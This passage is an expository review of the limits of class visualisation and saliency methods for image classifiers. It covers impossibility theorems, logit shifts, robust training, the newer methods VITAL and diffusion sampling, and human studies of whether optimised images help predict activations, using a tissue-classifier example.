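Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much the user must already know about $f$ for prediction to be possible. Knowing that $f$ is a neural network, the best possible fit to some data, piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping straight pieces) or monotone (never falling as the inputs rise, or never rising) is not enough. If $f$ is convex (never bulging above a straight line between two of its points), the error that the theorem guarantees drops to a quarter of the range, but the user still cannot reliably tell high responses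 from low ones. Prediction is not guaranteed even for an affine function (a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant) if it has more than one input. Exact prediction is possible for a constant function, and for an affine function of a single input because two points determine a line.

A known limit $L$ on the steepness of $f$ helps only if $L$ is small. In the one-dimensional version of the theorem, the user gains nothing unless $L$ is less than twice the average slope between the minimum and the maximum, which means $f$ has to climb fairly steadily from one to the other. Ordinary image classifiers are much too steep for this, since changes too small to see can turn an unlikely class into a near certainty.

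These worst-case results show that the images alone can never rule out unexpected behaviour, but not that such behaviour is common. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but leave open how often it does. Their theorems are also compatible with experiments in which people used optimised images to predict a unit's responses better than chance. People's assumptions may hold for those units, but there is no known way to tell beforehand whether they hold for another unit.

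The theorems also allow a prediction to fail on an image that is not a real patch. In the proof, this image lies halfway between the two extremes, and for a classifier that could be a pixel-by-pixel blend of two optimised images, which no scanner would produce. The theorems also leave out some of what the user of a tissue classifier knows. Besides knowing that it fits some data well, the user knows which patches it was trained on and how accurate it is on held-out ones. Whether this extra knowledge is enough depends on what the training patches have in common.

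### Crowded glands or blue stain

Describe each patch by two numbers between 0 and 1: $a$ for how crowded its glands are, and $b$ for how far its stain leans towards blue. Let two classifiers compute a tumour score as

$$f_{\text{gland}} = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad f_{\text{stain}} = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

The gland classifier and the stain classifier both have their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, so a perfect class visualisation would show crowded glands in a blue stain for both. For a patch with equally crowded glands but a pinker stain, at $(1,0)$, the gland classifier gives 0.9 and the stain classifier gives 0.1. A user who has seen only the extremes can't tell the classifiers apart, so any score they predict for both will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

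Accuracy may not distinguish the classifiers either. If the slides with the most crowded glands were also the bluest, so that $a = b$ in every training patch, both classifiers would output $a$ for every patch. Testing on held-out patches from the same slides would not reveal the difference. A developer most needs help in this case, because the shortcut can go unnoticed. The class visualisation shows the blue stain, which could raise suspicion, but it does not show how much the classifier depends on it.

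(The appendix to *Don't trust your eyes* lists a minimum at $(0,0)$ among the cases in which the user can recover an affine function exactly. In this example the extremes fix only the constant and the sum of the two weights.)

A penalty on the image can help. If the search maximises $f - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, the peak moves to $(0.9, 0.1)$ for the gland classifier and to $(0.1, 0.9)$ for the stain classifier, so each image matches its classifier's weights, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularisation could make affine functions predictable. A deep network has no single set of weights for the image to match, and the penalised peak is still only one point on a complicated surface.

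The gradient distinguishes the two classifiers without any search, because at every patch it is $(0.9, 0.1)$ for one and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for the other. A saliency map would not make this difference obvious, since the real gradient is taken over pixels and a change of stain affects nearly all of them. To find the effect of the stain, a developer would multiply each pixel's gradient by the change that a slight colour shift makes there and add up the products, a sum that a heat map of gradient magnitudes does not show.

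The gradient's advantage is also local. Consider a third classifier that stops responding to crowding once $a$ reaches 0.5:

$$f = 0.9\,\min(1, 2a) + 0.1b.$$

At a patch with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, so a slight change in the stain would alter the score but a slight change in crowding would not. Removing the crowding altogether, however, would drop the score from 0.95 to 0.05. A pathologist would more likely ask about this larger change, because it shows what would happen if the glands were normal.

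*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyses functions that follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep ripples. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of $x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. The gradient at one point therefore gives the slope of a ripple and does not show the overall trend.

### A shift that every logit shares

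Class visualisations and gradient saliency maps share another weakness, which comes from softmax. Adding any function $g(I)$ of the image to the logits of all the classes leaves the differences between the logits unchanged, so the probabilities for every image stay the same, as do the predictions, accuracy and training loss. But the image that maximises $S_c + g$ can be quite different from the one that maximises $S_c$.

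Suppose a classifier has the logits $a$ for tumour and $-a$ for stroma, where $a$ is again the crowding of the glands. Adding $g = 5b$ to both gives $a + 5b$ and $-a + 5b$. The class visualisations of tumour and stroma then both turn intensely blue, and a reader would conclude that the classifier relies on the stain, although its probabilities do not depend on it. Adding $g = -3a$ instead makes the tumour logit $-2a$, which is highest when the glands are not crowded, so the tumour visualisation would lack the feature that makes the classifier predict tumour.

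Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the argument for gradients. The gradient of the shifted logit is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial I},$$

so a suitable $g$ can put any pattern into a saliency map. In the example with $g = 5b$, the gradient of the tumour logit changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

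The problem also affects Grad-CAM, which builds its heat map from the last convolutional layers. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. The alteration radically changed the Grad-CAM heat maps computed from the logits but left the network's probabilities, and the heat maps computed from them, unchanged.

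That demonstration involved deliberate tampering. Ordinary training neither encourages nor discourages a misleading shift. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that softmax cancels the shift, so training puts no pressure on the network to relate it systematically to image content.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients often look sensible because a classifier also contains an unintended model of what its images look like. If all classes are equally common, $\exp(S_c(I))$, suitably scaled, can serve as the probability density of images of class $c$. Gradient ascent on the logit then climbs to the most typical image of the class under this model. The model includes $g$, which does not affect the predictions.

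To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network on small photographs in 100 classes and added a training term that brought the hidden model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory by their measures, but accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. A worse classifier can therefore have clearer gradients. By the same reasoning, a class visualisation that looks convincingly like tissue may mainly reflect the hidden model. Srinivas and Fleuret also say that activation maximisation may be of limited use for interpreting how a classifier discriminates between classes.

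The remedy is to subtract the mean logit. Adding $g$ to every logit also adds $g$ to their mean $\bar{S}$, so it cancels in the difference $S_c - \bar{S}$. For a classifier with a linear last layer, such as the one on UNI, this gives

$$S_c - \bar{S} = (w_c - \bar{w}) \cdot f(I) + (b_c - \bar{b}),$$

where $f(I)$ is now the feature vector again, and $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages of the weights and constants over all classes. In the earlier example of muscle and stroma, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ average to $(1,0)$. Subtracting the average leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whichever of the equivalent versions the training produced. The centred logit also equals $\log P_c$ minus the average of all the log-probabilities, so it contains nothing that the classifier's outputs do not.

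The size of the shift depends on how the classifier was trained. In plain gradient descent without weight decay, each patch changes $w_c$ in proportion to $P_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences add up to zero over the classes, so $\bar{w}$ keeps its random starting value. AdamW, which Gustav and colleagues used, rescales the update of each weight separately, so the changes no longer cancel exactly, but its weight decay pulls $\bar{w}$ towards zero. The shift in their classifier may therefore be small. Comparing the length of $\bar{w}$ with the lengths of the $w_c$ would show whether it is.

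Centring lets the search raise the score by suppressing the other classes, which is why researchers preferred raw logits to probabilities. With nine tissue classes, the target logit has a weight of 8/9 and each of the others has a weight of −1/9, so lowering all eight of the other logits by one point gains as much as raising the target by one point. The weights stay constant, however, so the search does not stall as the probability approaches one. The more recognisable tissue that Gustav and colleagues got from raw logits may also come partly from features common to all the classes, which do not help the classifier choose between them.

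### Guarantees for attribution

Saliency has an impossibility theorem of its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that divide a score among the inputs. Two popular ones, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, compare the image with a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. They are complete, which means that the contributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the baseline $\mu$:

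$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

They are also linear, so if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input receives the contribution its own function would give it alone.

Users often want to know whether a small change to an input would change the score. The theorem shows that, for a complete and linear method applied to a reasonably flexible class of models, no test based on the contributions is guaranteed to answer this better than a coin toss, because none can guarantee a higher rate of true alarms than of false ones.

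The difficulty comes from the baseline. With a single input, completeness forces the contribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline score, however the score varies between the two points. Suppose a patch has a stain value of 0.5, and the baseline stain value and score are both 0. If the score climbs to 0.6 by the time the stain reaches 0.3 and then levels off, the stain's contribution is 0.6, although a slight change in the stain at 0.5 has no effect. If the score instead rises to 0.3 and falls back to 0 just as the stain reaches 0.5, the contribution is 0, although the score is changing steeply there.

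The plain gradient does not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always distinguish inputs that matter from inputs that don't, provided the changes to them are small enough, but we cannot tell from the gradient at a patch how small they must be. Class visualisations have no comparable guarantee.

In experiments, even the gradient did poorly on images. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images (digits, clothing and photographs). They used each method to judge whether the output rises when a single pixel gets brighter, and whether the output is sensitive to that pixel at all. They varied the pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. All the methods came close to random guessing, although the gradient and similar local methods did much better on some tables of data. The researchers suspect that the networks for tables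 were simpler. A pathologist reads a saliency map by regions rather than single pixels, so the experiment does not directly measure how well the maps work in practice.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels in a patch, can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

All of these results assume that the user knows little about the function, and some guarantees return when the user knows more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it shrinks the range of behaviour that the function could still have, which they measure by how well the remaining candidate functions can fit random labels. A gradient is not informative if the function could be any differentiable function, but it is informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature. If the function is known to be linear, the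 gradient and one value determine it completely. Even when the function isn't known to be simple, an explanation can still be informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues worked with tabular data and left images to future research.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also relate attribution to a function's curvature. They consider complete, linear methods that give no credit to inputs without any effect. For a smooth function, such a method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is stable under small changes to the function, the function's curvature limits the size of the remainder, so these methods nearly agree on a nearly linear network. They regard the usual requirements as too restrictive and start instead from functions that equal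 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose an attribution for those, and add up the results. For networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, this yields exact formulas that still depend on the attribution chosen for the boxes.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a known limit $L$ on a network's steepness restores a guarantee if the user queries the network directly. (The limit does not rescue Integrated Gradients or SHAP.) Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. A test with $n$ evaluations at random points raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

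$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give a detection rate of 92 per cent. For ten inputs that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 evaluations, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A developer therefore cannot test every combination of pixels in a patch, but can treat stain colour as a single input, shift it in several steps and record the score each time. Without a known limit on how steeply the score can change, this carries no formal guarantee, but it measures how much the score depends on stain, which the class visualisation in the gland example did not settle. The developer has to suspect the stain first, and an optimised image may prompt that suspicion. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend such images for exploring a network, not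 for confirming a claim about it.

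## Tests of whether networks process optimised images like real ones

The theorems do not establish how ordinary trained networks behave, but researchers can measure it. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a class visualisation and real images of that class produce similar activations inside a network, as they should if the visualisation shows what the network responds to in the real images.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

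They used Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and visualised units in its last layer because each responds to a known class. They chose ten classes at random and made ten images for each with Olah and colleagues' method. They passed these images and correctly classified photographs through the network and compared the activations for pairs of images at 138 layers and sub-layers.

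Geirhos and colleagues compared a layer's responses to two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's values for each image from smallest to largest and correlates the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the values are in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They used a sample of the photographs because the largest layer has 802,816 values and comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years.

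Since any two photographs have something in common, they scaled the results between two baselines:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The average correlation is $r_{\text{vis}}$ between a visualisation and photographs of its class, $r_{\text{same}}$ between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.2.

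The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a visualisation of "cat" differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for aeroplane photographs did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

To test whether visualisations produce different activations from photographs simply because they are unlike the training data, Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks lose 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy, and NINCO has only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of one class from either collection still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of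 its class did. So either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or the visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

### From different activations to "does not explain"

Geirhos and colleagues infer that the network processes visualisations and photographs along different paths. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

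A visualisation can score 0 and still share class features with the photographs. Photographs of any subject have smooth surfaces, consistent lighting and a background, which an optimised image may lack. Suppose, for simplicity, that these general properties add 0.20 to the correlation between any two photographs, and that shared class features add another 0.10. Photographs of the same class then correlate at 0.30 and photographs of different classes at 0.20. An optimised image with all the class features but only half the general properties would correlate at 0.20 with photographs of its class, and so score 0. The two extra collections cannot rule this out, because they also consist of photographs and both members of each pair came from the same collection.

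The correlation also counts every activation in a layer equally, although many hardly affect the class logit. Two images could therefore differ in most activations but agree in the few that matter for the class. A more direct test of whether the paths differ would be to compare each activation's contribution to the logit, for example the activation times its gradient.

The higher scores in the last layers are weak evidence that networks process optimised images like real ones. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations there need not come from the same path. Some similarity is also to be expected, because the search pushes the final features towards the weights of the class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed that such a match can mean little. They altered a photograph until its features in the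 second-to-last layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph, yet it looked almost unchanged.

The check casts doubt on one common use of class visualisations. If an image optimised for "cat" shows fur, the middle layers may not respond to that fur as they do to fur in a photograph. The image still shows a pattern that raises the logit, because the optimisation selected for it. The evidence is also limited to one older network, one visualisation method and ten classes.

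Passing the check would not make a visualisation trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. People can also build a network, even an adversarially robust one, whose visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on real images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualisations of a model that someone else trained.

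### The check on medical images

*Unveiling CNN Layer Contributions* (Mukaj, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, applied an adapted version of this test to photographs of skin lesions rather than microscope images of tissue. It used three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to separate benign from malignant lesions. In each layer, Mukaj took the visualisations of the five most active channels and again used Spearman correlation to compare their activations with those of real malignant lesions. Similarity rose with depth in all three networks, but in VGG16 it stayed below the middle of the scale. Mukaj concluded that none of the three fully passed the test.

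These results are hard to interpret. A single channel may respond to something that only some malignant lesions have, so even a perfect visualisation of that channel could differ from most malignant lesions. The comparison covered only the malignant class, and VGG16 classified 69 per cent of the test images correctly, against 83 per cent for ResNet50. Some of the photographs also contained hair, rulers or ink markings, which a network can use as shortcuts. Mukaj found it difficult to tell by eye whether the visualisations contained these features.

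In a version of this test for tissue patches, the patches in each pair should come from different patients and preferably different hospitals. Two tumour patches from the same slide share a stain and a scanner, which would raise $r_{\text{same}}$ for reasons unrelated to tumour. A gland can lie anywhere in a patch, so it would also make sense to average each channel over all positions before comparing. For the classifier on UNI, the natural quantity to compare is the class token at each layer.

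Similar tissues, such as muscle and stroma, can also make the score unstable, because $r_{\text{same}}$ may barely exceed $r_{\text{diff}}$. If the gap is only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, but that cutoff would still include layers with a gap of 0.02.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

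One response to unnatural visualisations is to change the network instead of adding a prior to the search. Engstrom and colleagues used adversarial training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ by

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the classification error on an image $x$ with label $y$. At each training step, the program searches for the change $\delta$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that increases the error most. It then updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. This makes the network less sensitive to the many tiny, coordinated pixel changes that produce static in activation maximisation.

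Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without this procedure, on ImageNet and on a version with its animal classes grouped into nine. They then maximised single features in the second-to-last layer, starting from noise or random photographs, with no penalties or random transformations. The ordinary networks often produced images that looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. The robust networks produced recognisable patterns, and each feature gave the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated a feature most also contained its pattern. Even when they used random shifts and rotations to optimise images for an ordinary VGG16, they found the results much harder to recognise than those from the robust networks.

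They judged all these visualisations by eye. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeated the comparison, also by eye, with a faster form of training that takes one search step for $\delta$ instead of seven. The patterns were slightly less complex but still much clearer than the noise-like images from an ordinary network.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that an image made without a prior comes entirely from the model, whereas with a prior it is hard to separate the prior's contribution from the model's. This is a good reason to consider the images faithful to the robust network. The images are not evidence about an ordinary classifier already in use at a hospital, because a robust replacement may rely on different features. Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

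The robust ResNet50's optimised images are still far from realistic. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a small network to tell Inception-V1's optimised images from photographs, and without retraining it also distinguished the ResNet50's with 99.2 per cent accuracy. However, optimised images and photographs produced more similar activations in the robust network than in an ordinary one, and for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image. This similarity is a more relevant sign of faithfulness than a natural appearance, because it means the search did not have to go far beyond the range of real images.

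Robust training might not remove a stain shortcut. A colour shift that changes each of a patch's 150,528 values by 0.1 has a length of about 39, whereas Engstrom and colleagues describe their $\varepsilon$ as quite small. A network can therefore be robust to every change used in training and still separate two hospitals by their stain. Its class visualisation might then show the stain more clearly, which would help a developer looking for the shortcut.

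### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class visualisation, the references are randomly chosen images of that class.

The program compares the images channel by channel. For example, a channel might have the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 at four positions in the optimised image, and 0.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 in a real one. The program sorts the real values and assigns the highest to the position where the optimised image has its highest, the second highest to the second, and so on. The targets are then 0.6, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.1, and the loss is the average squared difference from them, 0.205. The optimised image has three strong responses and the real one has only one, so the search has to weaken two of them. This discourages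 the repeated motifs common in activation maximisation. With several reference images, the program averages their sorted values first. It also adds the usual penalties on total variation and squared pixel values.

Görgün and colleagues compared their images with those from the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, which maximises the class score and also uses statistics of the network's features. They measured how often the visualised network assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text descriptions, did the same. The table gives the percentages for a convolutional network and a large vision transformer.

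| Images | ResNet50: own network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: own network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

The networks assigned most of the Fourier and MACO images to the wrong class. The search had maximised the intended class's logit, but another class's logit had risen even higher. For the vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs.

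In a study with 58 participants, people also found VITAL's images easier to understand. When they described images in their own words, the median similarity in meaning between their descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This tests whether people recognise the class, but not whether they learn what the network uses to recognise it.

VITAL's basic method for classes has a serious weakness in this respect, because its loss uses only layers below the logit and not the class's weights $w_c$. For the classifier on UNI, it would produce the same "tumour" image whatever the linear layer had learned. If a programmer swapped the weights for tumour and muscle, the method would still produce a tumour image for the label "tumour", but the classifier would now label that image muscle. The accuracy test would detect the swap, but it might not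 detect that a classifier relies on blue stain and ignores crowded glands, because a realistic tumour image would contain both and still get the right label.

Görgün and colleagues offer a partial remedy, mainly for units inside the network. They multiply each activation by its relevance to the target unit before matching the distributions. The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In one example, the target unit detects ears, but a channel in an earlier layer also responds strongly to the background. With relevance weighting, the background no longer appears in the visualisation. They also apply the weighting to class logits, where it makes the result depend on $w_c$. The image is then only as faithful as the relevance scores, which researchers also use to make saliency maps.

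VITAL's images would probably do better on the activation check of Geirhos and colleagues, but a good score would be weaker evidence than usual because VITAL already optimises images to produce activations similar to those of real images. A fairer comparison would use layers that VITAL does not try to match.

### Sampling from a diffusion model

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed describing a feature by a whole distribution of images instead of a single optimum. If $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation on image $x$, they look for the distribution $q$ that stays closest to $p$ while reaching a chosen average activation $m$:

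$$\min_q\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \ge m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. The solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ depends on $m$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each natural image keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. If 99 per cent of images have an activation of 1 and 1 per cent have an activation of 5, then $\beta = 1$ raises the share of the rare group to about 36 per cent, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to about 97 per cent.

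Zhou and colleagues contrast this with activation maximisation, which returns only the most probable image under a distribution defined by the activation and the penalties. In high dimensions, that image can differ greatly from a typical one. For example, if a prior treats every pixel as independent noise around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every image drawn from the prior looks like static.

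The method uses a diffusion model to approximate $p$. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps. At each step, the program predicts the finished image, computes the feature's activation on it, and adjusts the noisy image slightly to raise that activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a vision network pretrained on photographs without labels. They visualised 100 random features found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, rather than class logits. They compared their method with MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text prompt, and tuned all three to similar average activations (16.2 for theirs, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer). Their images scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and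 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second automatic quality measure, the difference between their method and DiffExplainer was negligible (6.78 against 6.75).

Four people and two AI models also rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The raters' written descriptions agreed slightly more closely for the new method.

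The matched activations show that the new images excite the features about as strongly as MACO's. The quality scores and ratings show that the new images are clearer, but do not test whether the concept people see in them is the one that drives the feature. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

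A diffusion model trained on tissue images can mislead in the same way as a learned generator. If a tumour logit depends only on blue stain, but 80 per cent of the bluest patches in the diffusion model's training data have crowded glands, about 80 per cent of its bluest samples will also show crowded glands.

With many samples, however, a developer could tell whether the classifier ignores the glands. The formula for $q$ changes an image's probability only through $s(x)$. If crowded glands have no effect on the logit, they should be as common in the samples as in real patches with the same stain. If they raise the logit, they should be more common in the samples. This comparison requires accurate sampling, and training data in which the stain and crowded glands do not always occur together.

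## Experiments on whether people learn from optimised images

Even if a network processes an optimised image differently from a photograph, people may still learn something true about the network from the image. Researchers have tested this by asking people questions with known answers about a network, and comparing how often they answer correctly with and without optimised images. All of these experiments used networks trained on everyday photographs, and most concerned single units inside the network, not class logits.

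### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use reference images to predict the activation of units in Inception-V1. Each unit was one channel of a layer, with its activation averaged over all positions. In each trial of the main comparison, a participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very little. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either images optimised with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method or real photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers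 had included only as a simple baseline.

Ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with real ones. Without reference images, they were correct close to 50 per cent of the time. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with real ones.

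Publications often show a single optimised image per unit. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored about 65 per cent if it was optimised and 73 per cent if it was real. Adding more images helped, and so did adding images with low activations, but both helped more when the images were real.

Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published examples make the method look better than it is. Participants did slightly better on units chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people. The easy units tended to have reference images with clear object parts or shapes, while the images for difficult units varied widely or matched no human concept.

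The real reference images had an advantage because they came from the extremes of the same collection as the test photographs. In the earlier example of cows on grass, a participant who mistook the grass unit for a cow detector would still pick the right photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show people how units behave on real images. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the participant would wrongly expect the unit to respond to a photograph of a cow on a beach.

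### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Optimised images ought to be better than real photographs at showing which part of a photograph a unit responds to, because an optimised image is supposed to contain only what raises the activation. In real photographs, dogs' eyes usually appear together with dogs' faces, so a viewer cannot tell which of the two the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again with Inception-V1. They took a photograph that activates a unit strongly, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They positioned the square to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Both copies show the same scene,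 so recognising the subject is not enough to choose correctly.

The main experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each:

- nine optimised images
- nine real photographs
- a mixture of the two
- real photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot
- no reference images

Participants without reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. They could do better than chance because a square over the main object usually lowers the activation more than a square over the background. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have given 63 per cent. Accuracy rose to about 67 per cent with optimised images, and to 66 to 67 per cent with the other three kinds of reference image, which included real photographs. Optimised images therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between accuracy without reference images and a perfect score.

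Two of the researchers answered all the trials themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The averages are uncertain by 3 to 5 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for optimised images but is unlikely to have missed a large one. Results also varied widely between units. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of what drives the unit, or a lot else as well.

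*Sparks of Explainability* reports a similar occlusion experiment with 174 participants, who saw images made with the Fourier method, images from two versions of MACO, or no images. The choice of visualisation affected accuracy overall. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the Fourier method and no images, or between the two versions of MACO, so MACO accounts for the effect. Participants found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the case of a classifier built on UNI, which is also a vision transformer.

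### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

The first two studies used one old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two different photographs for nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With real reference images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and larger networks or larger training collections did not help. Optimised images helped less than real ones for every network on which the researchers tried them.

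One of these networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that optimised images from this kind of network were much clearer. People learned significantly more from its optimised images than from those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but they still learned far more from real photographs.

The researchers did not optimise images for the vision transformers. They knew of Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure but thought one of its steps was hard to justify.

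They then made the task slightly harder for two networks by using test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were optimised, and dropped sharply when they were real. The reference images were the same as before, so what people had learned from the extremes did not carry over even to photographs close to them. The theorems about maxima allow this failure, and the experiment found it in ordinary networks with real photographs.

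### A successor with an AI judge

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of human participants. They tested features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from two vision transformers. For each of 1,000 features per benchmark, the language model judged five pairs of photographs, choosing which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation, which made it harder to choose correctly by matching the general subject.

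The new kind of evidence is related to activation maximisation but stays closer to real images. Each picture is made by raising or lowering one feature in the network's internal representation of a photograph and decoding the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 on a collection of bird species and on ImageNet. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Evidence given to the judge | Bird species | ImageNet |
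|---|---|---|
| Text description of the feature | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Photographs with high activations | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| High activations and edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| High and low activations | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| High and low activations and edited pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

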